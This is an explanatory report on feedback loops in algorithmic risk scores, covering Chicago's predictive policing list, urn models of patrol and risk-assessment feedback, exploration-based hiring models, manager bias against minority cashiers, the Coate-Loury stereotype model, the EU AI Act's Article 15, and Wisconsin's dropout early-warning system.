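On 26 March 2013, the department put 426 people on the list. Each district was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone with a risk at least 500 times that of the general public. Headquarters staff then changed some of the names, using their own police intelligence.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the pilot, reports that district commanders received almost no instructions on what to do with the list. In 7 of the 22 districts, officers went looking for listed people, usually at home. In 10, they made contact if they noticed a listed person, especially one who was acting suspiciously. The other 5 did some of both. In one district, the commander also visited listed people with someone from a charity that coordinated services. Nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds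 of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at the department's management meetings.

### What happened to people on the list

The department would not assign people to the list at random. It also did not always follow its own cut-offs, so the evaluation could not compare people just above and just below them. Because these departures left some high scorers off the list, the evaluation used those people to build a comparison group.

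The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They estimated each person's chance p of being listed from age, sex, race, arrests, contacts with police, links and risk score, then weighted the person by p/(1 − p). Someone with an 80% chance of being listed counted as four people, and someone with a 20% chance as a quarter of a person. The weighted group was about as informative as a sample of 273 people. Listed people still had higher average risk scores (269 compared with 209) and more second-degree links, so the researchers also adjusted for those differences when comparing results after one year.

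| Outcome | Listed people relative to comparison group | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Recorded on a police contact card | 1.48 | Yes |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 | No |

The list did not measurably protect the people on it. It also had no detectable effect on the city's homicide rate, which was already falling. Only 3 of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year were on the list, so preventing all three deaths would have reduced the total by less than 1%.

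The figure of 2.88 for shooting arrests is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers tested five measures of gun violence. If the list had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong on at least one of them roughly one time in 15.

### Explaining the extra arrests

Saunders and colleagues found little evidence that the effect, if real, arose because police attention provoked listed people into committing more shootings. Shooters and victims are often the same people, yet listed people were no more likely to be shot, and nobody the researchers interviewed mentioned a surge in violence.

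More contact with police might also have exposed more of the shootings that listed people committed, just as closer supervision can expose more wrongdoing by people on parole. Listed people did have more contact with officers, but in a statistical analysis this accounted for almost none of the difference in shooting arrests.

The researchers favour the explanation police gave them, that officers investigating a shooting looked through the list for suspects. This could lead to more arrests without any more shootings or street stops. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, said much the same to the Verge. Fortune (2016) reported him as saying that the programme "just got lost" among other initiatives until police needed to find suspects. Saunders and colleagues suggest that using the list this way may have helped police catch more perpetrators. It could also have led them to arrest innocent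 people on the list, and arrest counts do not separate the two.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Headquarters staff chose some of the names using intelligence that was not in the researchers' data. If staff added people whom detectives already suspected of shootings, those people would have been arrested more often even without a list. The dates of the shootings give little help in choosing between the explanations, because the researchers had them for only five of the nine arrests. One of those five shootings happened before the list existed, so the list could have led to that arrest but not to the shooting. The best explanation is probably that police used the list to find suspects, as they described doing, but the evidence for how much this raised arrests is weak.

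Saunders and colleagues tested the effect of being listed and did not test how well the scores predicted. Some later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper, states that the list was shown to predict future arrest and not involvement in gun violence. Listed people were murdered at about twice the rate of the 17,754 others with links, but this is also weak evidence because it rests on only three deaths.

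### Later versions of the list

Hollywood notes in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a presentation to the National Academies, that the pilot's list never changed during the evaluation year, so there was little opportunity for feedback. Later versions offered more. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes version 5, which predicted whether someone would be the victim or offender in a shooting within 18 months. Its inputs included arrests for weapons, violence and drugs. It scored everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, about 400,000 people by 2018, but not people who had been shot and never arrested. Arrests counted even if they did not lead to a conviction.

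From March 2015, officers mentioned the scores in arrest reports. Commanders could use them to help select people for a programme of tougher prosecution, and people whom the police warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if arrested again. An arrest could raise a person's score, which could then make the next arrest more likely or more serious.

This could also make the list look more accurate. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If an arrest for a shooting counted as involvement, detectives who looked for suspects on the list would have raised that percentage. In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe, the writer Cathy O'Neil repeated her complaint that police arrested people on their lists and then cited the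 arrests as evidence that the lists were accurate.

Nobody measured how strong this feedback was. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither the department nor the RAND Corporation, its contracted evaluator, assessed versions 2 to 5. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, when it introduced a sixth version, so arrests in that period could not affect anyone's score until then. It shut down the programme on 1 November 2019.

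In a Los Angeles programme called LASER, scores fed later scores more directly. Hollywood reports that the programme selected "chronic offenders" partly by their number of police contacts, then told officers to look out for them. Any resulting contact could count towards the next selection. Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019, according to the R Street Institute.

### Patrols that follow recorded crime

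Nobody measured these loops over several rounds, so the argument that their effects accumulate relies mainly on mathematical models. The best-known model concerns places rather than people. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. It represents the crime records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day follows the same steps.

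1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to that neighbourhood and put the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with probability λ_A in neighbourhood A or λ_B in neighbourhood B.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

If the urn holds n_A and n_B balls, the chance that the next ball added belongs to A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

When the two crime rates are equal, this is A's current share of the balls, so the records don't tend towards an even split. A's share eventually settles at a fixed value that depends on the starting records and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This differs from the convergence theorem for retraining, in which the starting point stops mattering.

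When the rates differ, all the patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with more crime. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. If A and B have equal numbers of balls, the next ball added is B's with probability 11/21, or 52.4%. If B has 90% of the balls, the probability is 90.8%. This probability is always a little higher than B's current share, so that share tends to rise towards 100%, even though B has only 52.4% of the crime.

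Reaching that long run can take an extremely long time. In this example, the ratio of B's balls to A's grows only as the tenth root of the number of A's balls, so going from an even split to nine to one would typically require A's balls to multiply about 3.5 billion times. A larger difference in crime rates speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the busier one was receiving all the patrols, although it had only 56.7% of the incidents. The simulation also removed about 1% of the balls each day, which gives new records more weight, but the researchers report similar results without this.

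The result also depends on police finding all the crimes themselves. Residents report many crimes, regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both reflect the true rates, the researchers' formula gives A 46.4% of patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, close to the correct 47.6%. In the Oakland example, the busier neighbourhood gets about 60% instead of 56.7%. Runaway feedback is therefore a much greater concern for drug possession, which police mostly discover, than for burglary, which victims usually report. However, when the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial system for forecasting crime locations, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes.

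Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover. The chance of discarding a record equals the share of patrols sent to the neighbourhood where the crime was discovered. Suppose neighbourhoods A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and police spend 900 of 1,000 days in A and the other 100 in B.

| Neighbourhood | Days patrolled | Crimes discovered | Share discarded | Records kept |
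|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The remaining records correctly show equal crime. Ensign and colleagues found that the urn then converges to the true ratio of crime rates, and in the PredPol simulations the forecasts fluctuated around it. A police department could do this without changing its forecasting software, but it would need to know which crimes officers had discovered and how likely it had been to send officers to those places.

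The correction also assumes that an officer finds crime at the true rate in both places. If officers search more people per visit in A, discarding records in proportion to patrols will not remove the extra records from those searches. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if recorded crime does not follow true crime.

### Decisions that build up on a person's record

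A person's criminal record can grow in a similar way. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, models a person whom the authorities assess many times. Let X_i be 1 if decision i treats the person as high-risk and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the chance of a high-risk decision at that point.

Laufer's model is also an urn, but each person has a separate one. It starts with one "high" ball and one "low" ball, and each decision adds a ball of the kind drawn. Just before decision i − 1, the urn holds i balls. If H of them are high, then p_(i−1) = H/i. The decision adds one ball, which is high if X_(i−1) = 1, so

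p_i = (H + X_(i−1)) / (i + 1).

Substituting H = i · p_(i−1) gives the update

p_i = p_(i−1) · i/(i + 1) + X_(i−1)/(i + 1).

Suppose Alan and Brian both start at 50%. The first decision treats Alan as high-risk and Brian as low-risk, and all later decisions about them happen to be the same.

| Before decision | Previous decision | Alan | Brian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | High for Alan, low for Brian | 66.7% | 33.3% |
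| 3 | High for both | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | Low for both | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | High for both | 66.7% | 50% |
| 6 | Low for both | 57.1% | 42.9% |

The gap shrinks from 33 points to 14 because each decision is a smaller part of a longer record. But Alan is more likely than Brian to receive further high-risk decisions, and on average this exactly offsets the narrowing. If a person's current chance is p, the average next value is p · i/(i + 1) + p/(i + 1), which equals p. People like Alan therefore stay at 67% on average and people like Brian at 33%. Over ten decisions, people like Alan can expect seven high-risk decisions and people like Brian three.

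Laufer also argues that a tiny bias between groups can grow over repeated decisions. In this version of the model, the average difference in risk between groups stays the same, for the reason just given. But the difference in the number of high-risk decisions on their records grows, and so does the spread between people who began alike.

How far people's risks spread out depends on k, the number of balls each decision adds. With k = 0.1, the first decision separates Alan and Brian by 5 percentage points, and everyone's risk stays fairly close to 50%. With k = 10, it separates them by 83 percentage points, and most people end up near 0% or 100%.

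Pretrial detention in Philadelphia raised the chance of conviction by about 6 to 14 percentage points, which corresponds to a k of about 0.13 to 0.33, below Laufer's starting value of 1. The comparison is loose because a conviction is not another high-risk decision. Even with these lower values, the model implies that people who all began with a probability of 50% would eventually have probabilities that vary with a standard deviation of 12 to 19 points.

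That estimate assumes that the effects of decisions never wear off and that high-risk treatment always raises later risk, although supervision in England and Wales lowered reoffending. Laufer also assumes that the order of past decisions does not matter, but notes that this may be wrong because the PSA treats recent missed hearings differently from old ones. He calls the simulation results "purely theoretical". His undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2020), found that incarceration was associated with more future convictions in Philadelphia court records, but it relied on statistical controls to separate cause from selection.

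### Why a validation study cannot detect accumulation

A validation study usually scores a group of people once, follows them for a year or two and checks whether those with higher scores were rearrested more often. Such a study can confirm that a difference in risk exists, but it can't show whether earlier decisions created it.

Suppose 300 people all start at 50% in Laufer's model, and p is also their chance of rearrest. After two decisions, about 100 will have two high-risk decisions and a risk of 75%, 100 will have one and a risk of 50%, and 100 will have none and a risk of 25%. If a study begins at this point, about 75, 50 and 25 people in the three groups will be rearrested. The score is perfectly calibrated, yet the decisions created all of the differences between the groups. After many decisions, its AUC approaches 0.83, higher than PATTERN's 0.775, although everyone started out identical.

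However long people are followed, records alone cannot show whether a high-risk decision made someone riskier or correctly identified someone who already was. In a second hypothetical population, each person has a fixed risk, anywhere from 0% to 100% with equal probability, and decisions have no effect on it. After two decisions, a third of these people will have two high-risk decisions, a third one and a third none, as in the first population. Any given sequence of decisions, whatever its length, has the same probability in both populations.

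Researchers can separate the two explanations if something unrelated to risk changes the first decision. They could compare defendants whose first cases went to strict judges with those whose first cases went to lenient ones, and follow both groups through several later arrests and scores. If early decisions have lasting effects, the groups' average scores will remain apart. If the effects fade, the scores will converge, and if people's underlying risk is fixed, the decision will not change it. The detention studies described earlier measured only the first step of this process.

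The same approach would work for patrols. A police department could send extra patrols to randomly chosen areas for a few months, then check whether its forecasts for those areas stayed higher after patrols returned to normal. It would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers go, such as a victim survey.

Existing data from Chicago can only partly show whether police risk scores feed later scores. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) describes work by Rotaru and others that compared recorded violent and property crime with arrests across the city. Arrests rose with crime in wealthier areas, but fell in poorer areas without a matching fall in crime. Arrests can therefore be a misleading guide to changes in crime, but the work didn't test for feedback, because no police department was using the researchers' forecasts. The city has also published data on about 400,000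 people scored by the Strategic Subject List. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the file covers their demographics, criminal histories and arrests from 2012 to 2016. To find out whether the list's effects changed later scores, researchers would also need each person's successive scores and a record of how officers responded to them.

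## Hiring: unobserved applicants and performance shaped by expectations

An employer that rejects an applicant because of a score cannot measure how well that person would have done the job, whereas police who act on a score may add to the person's record. If managers see the scores of the people who are hired, the scores could affect the training, shifts and scrutiny those people get, and therefore how well they work. People who expect a poor score whatever they do also have less reason to learn the skills a job requires.

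### Applicants nobody interviews

Suppose a firm interviews only people to whom its model gives at least a 10% chance of being hired. Applicants with theatre degrees actually have a 15% chance, but the firm has hired only one of the 20 it has interviewed. The model therefore puts their chance at 5%, so the firm stops interviewing them and gets no new outcomes that could correct the estimate. With a true rate of 15%, 20 interviews would lead to one hire or none about 18% of the time by chance.

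If the model instead overrates a group, the error tends to correct itself, because the firm keeps interviewing the group's members and finds that fewer get jobs than expected. Retraining therefore corrects overrating but leaves underrating in place.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a remedy on 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without meeting them, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The label was whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, so the missing outcomes were interview results, not job performance.

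Developers often avoid this gap by training a model to predict the recruiter's decision, or by counting everyone without an interview as not hired. Both methods train the model to reproduce past recruiters' decisions. The second is also the same mistake as recording "no rearrest" for people a court has kept in jail. Li and colleagues trained their models only on people who had interviews.

Their supervised model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired and chose those with the highest estimates. Their exploration model added a bonus for uncertainty:

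score = p̂(x) + α · B(x), where B(x) = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here p̂(x) is the predicted chance for someone with features x, x̄ is the average of those features, and V measures how much the features vary, summed over everyone in the training data. B is large for people who differ from the average in ways the firm has rarely seen. Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, so that the score approximates the top of a 95% confidence range, known as an upper confidence bound.

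In the simplest case, the only feature is whether someone has a theatre degree (1) or not (0). If 10 of 1,000 past interviewees have one, x̄ is 0.01 and V is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9. A theatre graduate's bonus is 1.96 × 0.99/√9.9, or about 0.62, while everyone else's is below 0.01. After the firm interviews 90 more theatre graduates, their bonus falls to about 0.19, however well they did. Their results affect p̂ instead, so if the interviews go badly, the firm stops choosing theatre graduates and has good evidence for doing so.

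Li and colleagues fitted both models to data from 2016 and 2017. They then had each model choose as many applicants as the recruiters did from January 2018 to April 2019, updating it after every 100 applications.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
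| Exploration model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The exploration model was not programmed to favour them, but it gave them slightly larger exploration bonuses on average because their records were somewhat less common in the training data. Over the 16 months, it produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model.

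Employers may not be allowed to use race or sex in a score. Without that information, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploration model's choices fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and its estimated hiring rate fell slightly. A supervised model with quotas matching the mix of applicants did much worse, with about 10% of its choices likely to be hired. Li and colleagues think this is because it had to fill its quotas from each small batch of applicants, even when a batch lacked strong candidates from some groups.

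### Estimating the missing interview results

The company never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so Li and colleagues inferred what would have happened to them by reweighting the people it did interview. This produced the estimates of 32% and 27%. If recruiters interview a tenth of the applicants with a certain record, each of those interviewees counts as ten applicants.

As with the bail data, this works only if selected and rejected applicants with the same record would do equally well. That assumption is more believable here because recruiters saw little beyond an online form. They did see some details that the data left out, such as the name of an applicant's university, when the data included only its rank.

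Li and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing strict and lenient screeners, since the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Applicants who passed strict screeners did no better at interview than those who passed lenient ones, which suggests that screeners were not spotting promise that the data missed.

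Another comparison requires no guesswork but covers only people who had interviews. Li and colleagues ranked these people with each model and with a third model that imitated recruiters' preferences. The company hired 16.7% of the people whom only the supervised model placed in the top half, compared with 7.5% of those whom only the third model placed there. The same comparison for the exploration model gave 16.6% and 6.3%.

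The leniency comparison also gives hiring rates for marginal applicants, who were interviewed or not depending on their screener. The company hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. This gap is smaller than its margin of error, and far smaller than the near-tripling that the reweighted figures imply. Both results can be right, because marginal applicants are not the ones a model would add first. Still, the evidence that the models chose better than recruiters is stronger than the evidence for the size of the improvement.

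It is less clear that exploration corrects a model's mistakes over time. Neither model visibly learned during the 16 months. One reason is that Li and colleagues could add an applicant's outcome to a model's data only if recruiters had also interviewed that applicant. If the model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five.

They therefore ran a simulation in which Black applicants' chance of being hired rose during 2018 until all of them would have been hired. The exploration model soon chose almost nobody else. The supervised model made the same shift much more slowly, because it rarely chose the Black applicants whose results would have shown the change. In simulations where a minority group's chance of being hired fell, the exploration model chose far fewer of its members once it had learned of the decline.

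Exploration cannot correct a biased label. The company's staff decided whom to hire, so if they undervalue some applicants, interviewing more of those applicants will only measure the staff's preferences more precisely. Ratings of job performance would be a better label, but Li and colleagues had them for only 296 people among the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. In the small samples they could check, higher model scores were associated with somewhat better ratings or more promotions, though not consistently.

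To learn how rejected applicants would perform, a firm has to employ some of them. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) simulates several hiring policies, including a work trial based on guidance from the job site Indeed. The firm picks twice as many people as it needs, employs half for 90 days and the other half for the next 90, then keeps the best performers. This doubles the number of people with a performance record, although all of them first had to do well at interview.

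### Cashiers whose managers expect less of them

Even a complete performance record can reflect what a manager expected. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. A computer program set their shifts to meet predicted demand, and unlike senior cashiers they could not ask for particular hours, so their assignment to managers on a given day was close to random. Minority and majority cashiers worked similar shifts under equally biased managers.

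French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so specialists in discrimination testing classified cashiers by name. They identified 28% as having North African or sub-Saharan African origins.

Managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, they sorted North African names to the same side of the screen as words such as "incompetent", and in another, they sorted French names to the same side as those words. Managers who were faster in the first of these rounds were scored as biased against North Africans. By the usual thresholds, 66% of managers had a moderate to severe bias, and 4% favoured minorities.

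Biased managers might manage all cashiers badly, so Glover and colleagues measured how each minority cashier's work changed from one manager to another and subtracted the corresponding change for majority cashiers. The table shows the effect of working under a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
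| Absent from a scheduled shift | 1.6% | Up 1 percentage point |
| Time worked beyond schedule, when present | About zero | Down 3.3 minutes |
| Articles scanned per minute | 18.5 | Down 0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | Up 1.2 seconds |

Each effect is statistically significant. The estimates are probably too small, because people's results on this kind of test vary a good deal from one sitting to the next. Glover and colleagues calculate that this variation alone would shrink the estimates by a factor of about 1.8.

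The effects on speed are small, but the effect on absence could lead to someone losing their job. New cashiers work about 110 shifts in a six-month contract, so a one-percentage-point increase in the absence rate means roughly one more absence, and the chain can dismiss them for more than three.

Glover and colleagues found little sign that biased managers were openly hostile to minority cashiers. In a later survey, which half of the cashiers answered, minority workers did not report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks. But they were less likely to remember the biased managers at all, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered. The most likely explanation is that biased managers spent less time with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. This would also explain why these cashiers stayed late less often, since a manager had to ask them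 to.

The chain's average figures did not show this, because minority and majority cashiers performed equally well overall. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain set a higher bar for hiring minorities, so the minority cashiers it hired were better workers, and that biased managers then brought their average performance down to that of majority cashiers. A hiring model trained on these records would predict equal performance from the two groups without accounting for either the hiring bar or manager bias.

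This study tests managers' associations about a whole group, which they may not have known they held, whereas a hiring algorithm's score is an explicit number about one person. A manager who sees that a new cashier scored poorly might ignore her, as the biased managers seem to have done, or might give her extra training, which would make the prediction self-defeating. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured which happens.

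An employer could test whether managers' knowledge of hiring scores affects performance by showing them the scores of a randomly chosen half of new hires and comparing how the two halves perform. Dane County used a similar design when it gave a judge risk scores in randomly chosen cases. The employer could also prevent any such effect by withholding the scores from everyone who supervises, trains or rates the people hired.

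### Two equilibria for the same workers

Expectations can also affect people before they apply. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled workers who decide whether to pay the cost of qualifying for a better job. Employers then decide who gets the better job based on each worker's group and an imperfect test result, without seeing whether the worker is qualified. The groups have the same abilities and costs.

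Suppose the better job is worth €10,000 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are evenly distributed between €0 and €10,000. Qualified workers pass a test 40% of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer loses three times as much from promoting an unqualified worker as it gains from promoting a qualified one, so it promotes people with unclear results only if at least 75% of them are qualified.

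| | Optimistic employers | Pessimistic employers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group they believe is qualified | 80% | 40% |
| Share of unclear results from qualified workers | 92% | 67% |
| Do they promote on an unclear result? | Yes | No |
| Qualified worker's chance of promotion | 100% | 40% |
| Unqualified worker's chance of promotion | 20% | 0% |
| Expected gain from qualifying | €8,000 | €4,000 |
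| Share of the group that qualifies | 80% | 40% |

If employers are optimistic about one group and pessimistic about another, they hold the second group to a higher standard, so fewer of its members find it worthwhile to become qualified, and both beliefs come true. An employer who checks these beliefs against the facts will find them correct and may wrongly conclude that the groups differ in ability.

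Coate and Loury also consider employers who update their belief after each cohort of workers, which is the same process as retraining. In this example, 80% of the next cohort qualify if employers believe that at least 50% of workers are qualified, and 40% qualify if employers believe the share is lower. Both outcomes are therefore stable under small errors, and moving from 40% to 80% requires raising employers' belief to at least 50%.

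A single employer cannot end the bad equilibrium, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. If one employer in ten started promoting workers who were judged pessimistically and had unclear results, the expected gain from qualifying would rise to €4,400, and only 44% would qualify. At least a quarter of employers would have to change together, and they would lose money on these promotions until workers responded. The bad equilibrium would also disappear if a bad promotion cost less than twice what a good one earned, because employers would then promote workers with unclear results even while pessimistic about them.

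An exploration bonus would not help here. It corrects false beliefs by collecting data, but the pessimistic belief is true, so more interviews would confirm it. Coate and Loury note an exception for workers who acquire their skills after joining a firm. Their employer could change its promotion standard, wait for them to respond and discover that its belief had been affecting the result.

Affirmative action, which Coate and Loury model as a rule requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate, can make things better or worse. In the example, employers promote 84% of the favoured group. If the other group makes up less than about 19% of workers, employers will comply by promoting many of its members who fail the test, rather than by promoting fewer people from the favoured group. Unqualified workers in the smaller group then have a good chance of promotion, so workers in that group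 gain less by qualifying. The group's qualified share falls from 40% to 27%, then 22%, and settles at 20%. Promotion rates are now equal, but the belief that the groups differ is more accurate than before. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

The rule works better in other cases, such as when the test reveals little about who is qualified. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable. In the example, a payment of €2,500 on promotion would raise the expected gain for the group that employers judge pessimistically from €4,000 to €5,000, enough for half of its members to qualify. Employers would then become optimistic, and the payment could stop.

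The simplest remedy in Coate and Loury's model is to make employers treat workers with the same test result the same way, whatever their group. Coate and Loury set this aside because a regulator usually can't see everything an employer relied on. An algorithm's scores and cut-offs can be kept on file, so the rule might be easier to enforce for automated screening than for the interviews and personal judgements they had in mind.

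Laboratory evidence only partly supports the theory. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the equilibrium in which affirmative action removes the stereotype. They did not reproduce the patronizing equilibrium, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are sure to happen.

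No measurements of how hiring scores affect applicants' investment in skills support or contradict applying the model to hiring. The effect would depend on applicants knowing or guessing how people like them are scored. Applicants who don't know about a score can't be discouraged by it in advance, though repeated rejections might discourage them.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable mitigation measures. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, allocate tasks to workers, or monitor their performance.

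These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The rule in Article 15 most clearly fits a screening model that keeps updating on the applicants it has chosen. It could also cover a score that affects how managers treat new staff, if the system then learns from their performance. But Li and colleagues report that firms commonly train a model once and leave it unchanged. The rule would not seem to apply to such a model, because it does not keep learning, even if the vendor later builds a replacement from records the model helped create. The self-confirming beliefs in Coate and Loury's model are even harder for the rule to address, because they depend on the combined behavior of many employers, which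 no single developer controls.

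## School dropout warnings in Wisconsin: testing whether a score has an effect

There is no evidence on whether hiring scores change how people work, but researchers have tried to measure how a risk score affects schoolchildren. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which predicted whether each pupil would finish high school on time. A dropout warning is meant to be self-defeating, because it should prompt the school to help the pupil and so prevent the dropout. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether this happened.

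### How Wisconsin scored its pupils

The state scored pupils in the years before high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists the main inputs as attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, along with the pupil's school and demographic group. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 means 60% of similar pupils in earlier years graduated within four years of starting high school.

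The department set a cut-off of 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most pupils. It labelled a pupil high-risk if the score plus the margin was below the cut-off, and low-risk if the score minus the margin was above it.

| Category | Approximate score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
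| High risk | Below 75.5 | 11% | Under 70% |

The department recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first, but did not require it. High school counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which new pupils needed attention, and might then offer them tutoring, counselling or other help available at the school. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. About two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year to see the scores.

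The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80, but understated their chances of graduating. White pupils who scored about 35 and other pupils who scored about 60 both graduated about 80% of the time. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of others who were equally likely to drop out.

Successful warnings would also make the scores look too pessimistic, but these gaps of 20 to 45 points are much larger than any effect the researchers found near the cut-off. So most of the pessimism probably came from the model itself.

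Each year, the department fitted a new model to the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it had. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used data on pupils who were in that grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The earliest available scores are from 2013–14, so the department had scored at least three of the five cohorts before they went through high school. If the warnings helped those pupils, the new model would underestimate the risk of similar pupils who got no help.

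### The effect of a high-risk label

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the label with a threshold comparison, like the one for parole supervision levels. They included only districts that logged on at least once a year, and their main analysis covered only pupils within one point of the cut-off.

| Comparison | Pupils | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
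| High instead of moderate risk | 1,888 | Up 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| The same, within half a point | 952 | Up 5.7 points | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| The same, within two points | 3,461 | Up 2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Moderate instead of low risk | 2,746 | Up 2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A rise of 5 points would be worth having, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But every interval includes zero, and the main estimate halves when the researchers widen the comparison to two points. Pupils on either side of the cut-off had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated the scores.

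The researchers also used a test called "predicting from predictions". They trained one model to predict graduation from pupils' records alone, and another from the same records plus the DEWS score and label. If the warnings affected graduation, the second model should be more accurate, because its data would show which of two otherwise identical pupils had received a warning. The two models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.863. However, the test works only if pupils with identical records sometimes get different scores. In Wisconsin this happened only because the DEWS model changed slightly from year to year, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

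Perdomo and colleagues published the study at a computing conference in June 2025, and they still wrote in the abstract that they could not reliably rule out that there was no benefit. No later study appears to have estimated the effect again. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. Its letter to districts said that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and did not mention the study.

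### "No effect shown" and "no effect"

The study did not establish whether the label had an effect. The interval, from −2 to 11.6 percentage points, is consistent with a label that has no effect and with one that helps 11 more pupils in every 100 to graduate.

The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the label raised graduation by 5 points, a study this precise would have a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time. To show that the label made no important difference, researchers would need a narrower interval, such as −1 to 1, that excludes every effect large enough to matter.

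How much an unproven effect matters depends on who has to prove what. DEWS used race as an input, and US civil rights law allows governments to treat people differently by race only when this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, reports that the findings alarmed Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, because preventing dropout could justify using race only if the system worked. Under her argument, an unproven benefit is a serious problem for the state. But a developer retraining the model can't assume that an unproven effect is zero, because the labels could still be several points too favourable.

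### How an accurate score can change little

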